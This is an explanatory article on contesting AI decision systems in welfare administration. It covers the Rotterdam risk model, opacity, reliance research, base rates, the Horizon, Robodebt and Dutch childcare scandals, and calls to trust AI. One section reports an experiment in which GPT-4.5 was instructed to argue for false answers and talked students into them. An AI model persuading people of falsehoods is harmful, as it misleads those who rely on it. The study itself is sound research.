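# Contestability of AI as a social practice: institutions, norms and cultures beyond trust

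## What does it mean to contest an AI system?

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview or a visit from an investigator. To contest such a system is to challenge it or one of its outputs, and to make a demand of someone responsible. Since the late 2010s, lawyers, designers and social scientists have studied how people do this, mostly under the name "contestability".

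Pepita Ceelie lives on benefits in Hoek van Holland, a part of Rotterdam. In 2021 she came under investigation for fraud. The city used a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, to give each of its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients a risk score, and hers was high. According to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), she had to explain to investigators why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. They took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing. An earlier investigation, in 2015, had also found none.

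If she wants to object, it is unclear at the outset what she would be objecting to and who would owe her an answer. She is an affected person, someone the system helps to make a decision about, and she never chose the system or used it. The consulting firm Accenture was its first developer, the party that builds it. The city took over development in 2018 and was also the deployer, the party that uses it on other people. City officials say that human consultants always made the final decision about benefits.

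### Trust, reliance and redress

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something, expecting it to act well without checking each time. Welfare offices often ask claimants for this trust. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department assessed the model's fairness itself, reported "minimal concerns" of discrimination in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), and kept the model running, with a plan to retrain it. A claimant who accepts this assessment on the department's word is trusting the department at least as much as the software.

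Reliance is acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. An investigator who has a low opinion of the risk score but opens Ceelie's file because it is near the top of the list still relies on the score. Overreliance is acting on an output more than its reliability in that case warrants.

Ceelie's innocence does not by itself show that Rotterdam over-relied on its model, because any screening method flags some innocent people. In Britain, the DWP checks existing Universal Credit claims through Targeted Case Reviews. Only 21 per cent of these find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. That figure covers the reviews in general, and the department is still testing a machine-learning model to choose them. Whether such a hit rate is acceptable depends partly on what follows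 a flag, since a short phone call burdens a claimant far less than a suspended payment. It also depends on how well the alternatives work. Rotterdam's auditors criticised the city for never evaluating whether its algorithms were better than the human methods they replaced, so nobody could say how much the city should have relied on the scores.

Contestation means challenging an AI output, a system, its use or its development, with a demand addressed to someone responsible. Another Rotterdam claimant, whom the reporters call Oran, went to court after the city accused him of fraud over a loan from a relative and wanted to withhold €6,000 from his benefits. He fought the penalty from 2018 until June 2021, when he cleared his name and got the money back after two appeals. The refund was his redress, which is whatever a successful challenge brings: a corrected decision, compensation, or a changed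 or withdrawn system.

Contestability is the property of a technical, legal and social arrangement that lets people contest and obliges someone to respond. Oran could contest his penalty, though the process was slow and took a heavy personal toll. His risk score was less contestable because the court case did not reveal it, and he had to file a separate request and wait five months to get it.

### Three sources of opacity

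Oran's trouble finding out his score is an example of opacity, which means that affected people cannot find out how or why a system produced a result. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), and the Rotterdam case has some of each.

One is deliberate secrecy. External auditors found that Rotterdam's residents had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The DWP says some of the criteria used by the model in its new trial must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. This is a serious concern, since a fraudster who knows the criteria can work around them, but secrecy also leaves honest claimants guessing. Oran could easily have guessed wrong. His file later showed that the city had picked him as part of a sweep of single men and that the algorithm had played no part, although his score was in the top 15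 per cent. If he had built his case on the algorithm, he would have challenged something that had not caused his selection.

Lack of technical literacy is another source, because reading code and models is a specialist skill. Rotterdam eventually gave reporters its model, training data and user manuals, which largely removed the secrecy. Ceelie could have done little with these materials in their raw form, so the reporters built an interface. She typed in her details and watched her score rise from 0.3483, the value for an average recipient, to 0.643, where 1 is the highest risk. The switch in gender from male to female alone pushed it past 0.5.

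Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the complexity of the model itself, which even experts can struggle to understand. A machine-learning model works on many variables at once, and its internal steps need not match any that a person would take. For example, her small neural network for reading handwritten digits does not break the task into parts such as spotting a horizontal bar or a closed loop. Rotterdam's model used 315 factors, including social workers' impressions of a person's appearance and how outgoing the person was. Ceelie could see that having an adult son raised her score and asked, "What does he have to do with this?", but the interface could not show the reason.

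The remedy for an AI system's opacity depends on its source. Publication addresses secrecy, and a competent adviser can make up for a claimant's lack of expertise, but neither helps much when the model's own operators cannot explain a particular score.

### Complaint, evasion and consultation

During her investigations, Ceelie turned to a Facebook group for people who have problems with the Dutch welfare system. Complaints posted there aren't addressed to anyone in particular, and nobody at city hall has to answer them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 43 disputes, excludes general online discussion for this reason, along with manifestos and scholarly critiques. It includes only cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of identifiable actors. That is a sensible way to sort cases, but online discussion can still be useful,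 because a claimant may learn from it that other people have the same trouble, or where to send a letter.

She might also ask her brother to bring cash next year. This would be evasion, which means getting around a system without confronting whoever runs it. Pi and colleagues call such tactics algorithmic resistance and distinguish them from contestation because they do not normally create a relationship of accountability. Evasion may well work better for the individual than an objection. But the city would not learn that anyone objected, and the next claimant whose brother gives them money would be no better off.

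Consultation is harder to tell apart from contestation, since both involve talking to the people in charge. Suppose Rotterdam invites claimants to a workshop on its next model. In *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui (2025) point out that in such arrangements the system's designers decide whether to involve others, and that involvement is mostly sporadic for lack of money and access to the right people. They also doubt that consultation can settle real conflicts of interest. They write as insiders, having spent years in a German project on AI for police intelligence in which ethicists and legal scholars made up a third of the consortium.

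Consultation and contestation are better distinguished by who controls the exchange than by whether it happens before or after a system launches. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 that people should be able to contest a system's assumptions and design choices while it is still in development. The city is consulting if it decides which questions are open and may ignore the answers, but a claimant is contesting if she can say that there should be no score at all and someone has to reply to that.

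### What people contest

Pi and colleagues sorted the targets of contestation into five kinds, and a claimant in Ceelie's position could in principle contest any of them.

Contesting an AI system usually starts with a single output, such as a wrong match or a refused application. Someone scored by a city's algorithm could demand that the city correct or explain her score. She could also challenge the design, for instance the use of gender or children as risk factors. The nationwide Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a similar design fault, in which the algorithm treated dual and foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

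People may also object to a system being used at all, and making it more accurate would not answer that objection. Ceelie and Oran both say that they do not want the city to judge vulnerable people by algorithm, however good the algorithm is. Other objections concern the institution's conduct, such as its failure to tell people about the model or the five months it took to close an empty case. People also contest infrastructure, though a benefit claimant is unlikely to start there. Residents have mobilised against the data centres that AI runs on over land use, environmental impact and the lack of public consultation.

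These targets overlap, and Pi and colleagues found that disputes often begin with one bad output and widen to the design and the organisation behind it. The choice of target limits the redress. Oran appealed over his own money and won it back. The city paused the model in 2021, after its auditors had reported on the model and on how the city developed and used its algorithms.

Developers and affected people may want different things from the same challenge. Hirsbrunner and colleagues observe that designers tend to see contestation as a way to improve the system, so they count abandoning the system as a failure, while for the people it affects, abandonment may be the best result available.

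### Why a button does not make a practice

Suppose Rotterdam adds a "contest" button to its benefits website. One well-known model of contestation, by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, has six parts: a decision, notice of the decision, notice that one can contest it, an explanation, a means of starting the challenge, and a review. The button supplies the fifth. In Ceelie's case the problem starts with the first, because officials did not regard the flag as a decision. It only determined whose file they opened. The DWP describes its own trial in the same way, saying that staff decide and the model helps to select cases. Someone who is flagged would therefore have no decision to challenge until the investigation is over.

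The last part, human review, can fail just as easily. Here it means reconsideration by a person with the information, competence and authority to change the decision. If the message goes to a clerk who cannot see or change the score, the button only collects feedback.

Hirsbrunner and colleagues conclude that design guidelines for contestability are meaningless if people lack the capabilities to use them, and they draw on the social theorist Theodore Schatzki to explain what else is needed. A social practice here means an activity that people share and recognise, held together by know-how, rules, and common aims and feelings. In *spaces of practices and of large social phenomena*, Schatzki describes practices as open-ended sets of "doings and sayings" linked to material things. *On structural change* (2023) uses the example of bourbon distilling in Kentucky. Distillers know how to do the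 work and can tell what their colleagues are doing. They have explicit rules, including a master distiller's warnings about mixing ingredients. The trade also accepts or prescribes certain ends and emotions, which Schatzki calls teleoaffectivities. Contesting a fraud flag can be described in the same terms.

Contesting an AI system depends on **shared know-how**. Ceelie would need to know that people can ask for their risk scores, as Oran did, and what a usable objection looks like. Officials need know-how too. For Schatzki, understanding a practice includes recognising when someone else is engaged in it and knowing how to respond. An official who reads her letter as rudeness, or as a late reply to a request for bank statements, lacks that know-how.

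**Rules** are explicit formulations such as statutes, deadlines and office instructions. Many of the rules in welfare offices bind the claimant. In British case reviews, people have 14 days to produce their evidence or risk losing the benefit, according to *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, a Polish-language report on the scheme from Polish Express. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through such reviews and raises significant doubts about how the scheme can keep its process fair. A practice of contestation also needs rules that bind the office, such as a time limit for answering an objection.

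**Common aims and feelings.** Claimants may want their money back, an apology, or the model withdrawn, and a group that has not agreed on which it wants will find it hard to act together. Few people will object, even through a procedure that works well, if they feel afraid and ashamed and officials treat an objection as a sign of guilt. One mother in Rotterdam would speak to reporters only under another name, for fear of repercussions from city officials, and the organiser of a support group there says the women are "really afraid of what the government can do to them".

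Hirsbrunner and colleagues think that contesting AI may require at least some basic knowledge of how the technology works. Schatzki's account allows for a looser reading, in which not every claimant needs this knowledge, because participants in a practice typically know different parts of what organises it. Ceelie may know her own file, a lawyer the appeal rules, and a journalist the model, but she needs a connection to the others.

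So far this is a theory of what to look for, without evidence that it predicts who objects or who wins. Hirsbrunner and colleagues say that practices of contesting AI are only emerging, and are easier to imagine or propose than to observe.

### From appeals to practices

The idea of contesting a decision predates AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required the government to give welfare recipients notice and an evidentiary hearing before cutting off their benefits. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* compares today's automated denials with that precedent. A *Goldberg* hearing presupposes an official who had reasons for the decision and can state them.

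Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, extends the right to contest a decision to certain automated decisions. People subject to them also have the right to human intervention and to express their point of view. The article was written for fully automated decisions, so it is open to argument whether it applies when a human acts on an automated score.

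Design researchers were meanwhile asking how to build systems that people could challenge. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) traces how the idea developed. In 2017 Hirsch and colleagues described contestability as humans challenging machine predictions, and were thinking mainly of the professionals who work with a system. Vaccaro and colleagues extended it in 2019 to the people affected by decisions. Sarra proposed a stricter definition in 2020, in which contesting requires arguments and not just an opinion. Those arguments need an explanation of both how the system reached its result and why that result is justified. The paper combines this work into a framework of five system features, such as explanations and human review, and six development practices, such as third-party oversight.

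They used "practices" to mean roughly everything that was not a feature of the software. Hirsbrunner and colleagues took the word more literally. They drew on Schatzki and on research into whistleblowing and how states dispute international norms to ask what makes it normal to object inside an organisation. Pi and colleagues studied actual disputes, including one over disability benefits in Idaho. Fourteen years into that dispute, the court-ordered replacement of the algorithm was still incomplete.

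## Do people and institutions rely on AI too much?

You can't tell whether someone has relied on an AI system too much unless you know how good its advice was. Outside the laboratory people often don't know this, and Rotterdam's officials didn't. Experimenters avoid this problem by fixing the quality of the advice in advance, then counting how often people follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for accepting a machine's recommendation and disregarding the evidence against it, which researchers first described in aviation.

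### When the adviser is wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave psychology students an AI adviser and controlled how often it was right. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each then discussed five of them by text message with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the experimenters recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

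Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Experiments 1 and 2 ended on a question that the student felt unsure about. Experiment 3 ended on one that the student had answered correctly and felt, on average, 95 per cent sure of. This was a harder test because the model had to talk students out of a right answer. The table gives the share of students who switched answers.

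| Experiment | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students learned the answers (123 people) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: students did not learn them (128 people) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students learned the answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: students did not learn them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who never saw the correct answers followed an adviser that had made four errors in a row about as readily as one with a perfect record. (The gap between 48 and 38 per cent in the last row could be due to chance.) Reliance on both the helpful and the unhelpful adviser was high from the start, and reliance on the unhelpful one fell only when students could see that it was wrong.

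In their first conversation with the model, participants were harder to persuade of a falsehood than of the truth if they felt confident about the question. The model persuaded 84 per cent of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. This difference disappeared on questions they were unsure about, which are the ones people are most likely to take to an adviser.

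These percentages may not hold in a benefits office. The participants were undergraduates with nothing at stake, and the model was allowed to lie. In Experiment 1, about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, so the model had less influence than the 61 per cent figure suggests. In Experiment 3, which had 420 participants in total, only 17 per cent of those given a one-line hint adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. A risk score on a caseworker's screen is more like the hint. However, a caseworker who overrules a score may have to explain why, whereas the students could ignore the adviser without consequence.

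Professional training reduces over-reliance on AI but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. A hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong this often, so the experiment shows how people respond to bad advice but very little about how often they get it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with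 20 radiology residents in which more training likewise protected against automation bias, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants.

Wrong advice from AI can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

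*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, varied how much detail and explanation came with the AI's advice. This changed how much people followed the advice but did not make them better at telling when to follow it. In one version, people followed 67.8 per cent of the correct advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of the incorrect advice. In another, they followed 77.4 per cent of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4 per cent of the incorrect advice.

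### Evidence against a general tendency to over-rely

In the same experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides were underreliance, meaning that they rejected correct advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had made fewer mistakes. They called this "algorithm aversion". Four years later Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also became warier once they had seen errors.

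People may also like AI advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and a control group with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI nor the human advisers changed how they divided the money. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers. A donation is a matter of values, so people may defer to AI less here than on a physics question where they suspect it knows better.

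Doctors sometimes underuse good advice from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* recounts an earlier randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage in reasoning over doctors with conventional resources. The model alone did well on the same cases, so doctors who trusted it blindly would have matched its performance. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists copied what a chatbot had prepared for them. Statistical analysis could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's material from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though doctors might still have relied on the chatbot in ways that notes do not record.

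Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the study closest to the welfare office in 2023, reporting three experiments from the Netherlands. They tested whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other information contradicts it. They found no such automation bias in any of the three. In one experiment, with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, a pattern called selective adherence. The experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not reproduce this result, though people often cite it as a finding about officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants were more cautious because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently been in the news.

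On this evidence, people tend to over-rely on AI when they know little about the subject and nobody shows them the right answer, but not as a general rule. Selective adherence would be a different worry. An official who overrides the computer for claimants he finds sympathetic and follows it for the rest can truthfully say that he uses his own judgement, and the claimants who lose out will have trouble proving that he treated them differently.

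### What a 95 per cent accurate flag is worth

The discussion so far has covered how people treat advice. How much weight advice deserves is a separate question, and intuition is an unreliable way to answer it.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 95 per cent of the honest ones.

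| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 5,900 people, and 4,950 of them, or 84 per cent, are honest. The reason is that honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields more people than a high success rate among the fraudsters. Written as a formula, the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent is

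(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

The 0.01 is the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. With a base rate of 10 per cent, the same detector would flag 9,500 fraudulent claims and 4,500 honest ones, so only about a third of its flags would be wrong. Someone who is told only that the detector is "95 per cent accurate" therefore cannot work out how likely a flag is to be correct.

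The detector is still useful. A flagged claim is 16 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, so an agency with few investigators has a good reason to start with the flags. Its hit rate would be only slightly lower than that of Britain's Targeted Case Reviews. But high accuracy does not justify trusting a single flag, because an agency that suspended payments whenever a claim was flagged would be wrong in five cases out of six.

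A second look can fix much of this if it is independent. A reviewer who is also right 95 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, would clear all but about 250 of the honest people and confirm about 900 of the fraudsters. Nearly four in five of the remaining accusations would then be true. But if she had seen the flag and went along with it four times in five when it was wrong, roughly as the inexperienced radiologists did, 3,960 honest people would stay under suspicion. Most of the agency's accusations would still be false, even though it could say that a human had checked every case.

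The 50 fraudsters in the "not flagged" column matter too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. People rarely contest errors of omission, since nobody complains about escaping a fraud check.

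### Horizon

Students in the experiments grew warier when someone told them the right answers. An institution that accuses people of owing money, however, gets much of its feedback from the people it accuses, and it can choose not to believe them. Three scandals show how long institutions can keep dismissing that feedback.

Horizon was accounting and stocktaking software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the British Post Office brought it into its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have. If they had less, the Post Office held them liable for the shortfall. Faults in the software made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money anyway and prosecuted many people for theft, fraud or false accounting. It could bring these prosecutions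 without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

In the seven years before the Post Office introduced its Horizon computer system, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters and staff a year. The prosecution rate then rose by 766 per cent, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. If the Post Office had thought about base rates, it would have asked whether a sudden wave of dishonesty among its branch managers was more likely than a fault in the new system.

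Subpostmasters had trouble challenging the figures because each faced the Post Office alone, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known errors. Staff on the Post Office's helpline told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Losing in court was ruinous. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, defended himself in 2006 against a civil claim for about £25,000. He lost, and having to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

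Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions linked to Horizon. Many more people were never taken to court but used their savings to cover shortfalls that did not exist.

Subpostmasters had a better chance of challenging the Post Office when they acted together. Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009, and others who recognised the same problems formed an action group. In the end 555 of them sued together, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon could create unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money resisting them, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports. Most convictions still stood after the ruling. In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed a drama that brought the already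 public story to millions of people, and within months Parliament had passed an Act that quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

By 31 July 2026, about £1,666 million had gone to more than 13,300 claimants, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The total includes interim payments, so some claimants are still waiting for a final settlement. Headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* indicate that police were focusing on 15 suspects at the end of November 2026. Subpostmasters who had used Capture, an earlier Post Office program that was also faulty, were still trying to clear their names in the Court of Appeal.

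### The presumption that computers work

English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who put forward computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, consulted on dropping the requirement. The Post Office supported the change, calling the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". According to the Law Gazette, the Commission concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

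In practice, much of the burden of proof moved to the defendant, even though the prosecution still formally had to prove theft. The prosecutor produced a Horizon printout showing a shortfall, and the court could presume the figure was correct. To rebut that presumption, the subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, which only someone with access to the system could get. The evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs, and a subpostmaster who did not know which faults existed could hardly say which logs she wanted.

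It is harder to say how much harm the presumption did by itself. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a journalist who follows the affair, notes that nobody seems ever to have quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. It may still have had an effect by making it seem unnecessary to ask whether Horizon was reliable. Section 69 would not necessarily have saved anyone either, because Fujitsu staff testified that Horizon was reliable and might have signed a certificate saying so. A duty to disclose known bugs would probably have helped more, if the Post Office had obeyed it.

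The presumption is still in force. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Text messages and phone data are computer evidence too, and if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, trials for rape and other serious crimes could take even longer. One answer would be to treat a text message differently from a figure that software has calculated.

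In March 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to change the law on computer evidence through the Victims and Courts Bill. The government offered a change to court procedure instead. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, objected that this "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could make a case without proper access to the system. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) followed in June, and most of the rules took effect on 5 October. Their explanatory note lists no change on computer evidence.

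### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt was a calculation anyone could do on paper. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took the tax office's figure for the whole year, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits until June. She correctly reports no income while she is claiming. Averaging spreads her wages over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. The arithmetic is correct, but it leads to a false conclusion for anyone with irregular work, including many people on benefits.

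The scheme then left her to disprove the debt. A letter told her to go online and confirm or correct the figures, which could require payslips from years earlier. If she did not reply, the department generally used the average. Early letters did not give the phone number of the team that handled the reviews. Previously, staff had often checked such discrepancies with employers before raising a debt, and much of the expected saving came from removing this work.

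Some people challenged their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each claimant got relief, but the scheme continued for everyone else. Individual challenges can thus correct many separate outputs without changing the system that produces them.

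Legal aid lawyers got around this by going to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that their client Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. A class action followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it was probably unlawful. The officials had better information than any participant in an experiment, and they also had a savings target, so automation bias does not explain much here.

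The government has refunded the roughly A$750 million it collected, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the royal commission led to a further claim. In September 2025 the government agreed to settle that claim for another A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. For most people, redress in 2026 consists of the earlier refund and any share of the second settlement they qualify for.

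### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Only the Dutch case involved machine learning. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high, so they had to work out for themselves what might be wrong with it. The model's use of nationality as a risk factor made matters worse.

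The tax administration used the model to choose whom to examine, but its interpretation of the law then caused most of the harm. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution to childcare costs could mean repaying a full year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Many families came under suspicion without the model, because investigators had targeted their entire childminding agency. The algorithm was therefore not to blame for all of the harm, and a milder repayment rule would have made a false flag far less serious.

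Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and some who demanded their files received pages with most of the text blacked out. The tax administration denied normal repayment plans to parents it labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. Parents could follow every step of the appeals procedure and still lose, because until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required full repayment.

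The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that many clients of one childminding agency had the same problem. Members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking ministers about it, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL obtained internal documents. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

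Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 who had applied. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000. Those who lost more, such as a house or a business, must go through a further assessment, and in 2026 many are still waiting for it to finish.

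## Why are calls to trust AI not enough?

Governments and companies often respond to scandals like these by promising to restore trust. In AI policy, trust has become a goal in its own right. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it named citizens' trust in AI as an overarching aim. The reasoning was that people use technology they trust, and must use it to benefit from it.

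AI can bring large benefits. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. AI support also cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. A hospital that rejected such a system out of general suspicion of AI would probably miss cancers it could have found.

Trust also saves people from having to check everything. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) lists the people he had trusted by 10:30 one morning, including his taxi driver, his pilot, the people who made his breakfast, and thousands of strangers who could have attacked him. He could not have checked them all in time for his flight.

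### Trust and trustworthiness

These are reasons to want trust in systems that deserve it. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, which is different from being popular. Maggetti (2026) therefore separates warranted from unwarranted trust in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and does the same for distrust. A hospital that rejected the Swedish screening system out of general suspicion would show unwarranted distrust. The subpostmasters' distrust of Horizon was warranted, while the Post Office's trust in it was not.

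A general campaign to raise trust can reduce both kinds of distrust. It would help the hospital, but if it had persuaded the subpostmasters, they would have stopped complaining and the faults would have stayed hidden for longer. Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, warn of "manufactured trust", which results from trying to maximise citizens' trust in AI regardless of how well the systems work. They accept that unconditional distrust can make public services less effective, but think fairness and accountability depend on some vigilance.

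*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) summarises a newer article in which Busuioc and Maggetti recommend calibrated trust, which depends on how vulnerable people are to a system, who answers for it, and whether it has proved trustworthy. An investigator with calibrated trust in the fraud detector from the earlier example would treat a flag as a reason to open a file, but not to stop a payment.

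How much authority a system should have also depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse. Maggetti illustrates this with two Soviet emergencies. In 1983 a satellite warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it a false alarm. A machine with the authority to retaliate might have started a nuclear war. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators had disabled automatic shutdown circuits, and a machine with the authority to overrule them might have prevented the explosion. Maggetti concludes that humans should have the last word when a false alarm would be worse, but that the machine may need it when a missed danger would be worse.

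By this rule, a fraud flag should have little authority, because wrongly stopping someone's rent money usually does more harm than paying a fraudster for another month. But people disagree about which error is worse, and an official with a savings target may weigh the two errors differently from a claimant. Maggetti calls the allocation of authority a political question and leaves open whether regulators could keep trust calibrated while the technology changes so fast.

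### Distrust without a choice

Advice to calibrate trust helps an investigator, who can decide how much weight to give a score, much more than it helps Pepita Ceelie, who had no say in whether Rotterdam scored her. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that most of the public are subject to AI rather than users of it. In the usual model of trust, which comes from research on workplaces, someone judges whether a colleague is able, well-meaning and honest, decides whether to accept the risk of relying on him, and then acts. A benefit claimant has neither the expertise nor the time to judge a model, may not know that it exists, and cannot opt out.

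Her distrust also gives the city no reason to improve. A shop loses sales when its customers stop trusting it, but people who need benefits will keep applying for them.

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A risk is a possible harm that follows from one's own decision, and a danger is one that comes from outside. The city takes a risk when it deploys a model, but for the claimant the model is a danger. Luhmann tied trust to risk, so on his view it makes little sense to ask claimants to trust the model.

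Knowles and Richards conclude that the public needs to trust the laws, regulators and auditors that control AI systems rather than the individual systems, much as diners rely on hygiene inspectors without visiting the kitchen. For this to work, developers would have to document their systems in a form that outside auditors can examine, and the auditors would need the power to stop harmful systems. People would also have to see this happen, for example through public announcements that a regulator has withdrawn a system. Knowles and Richards also think that explaining a model's inner workings to the public can reduce trust, because it suggests that people have to do the checking themselves.

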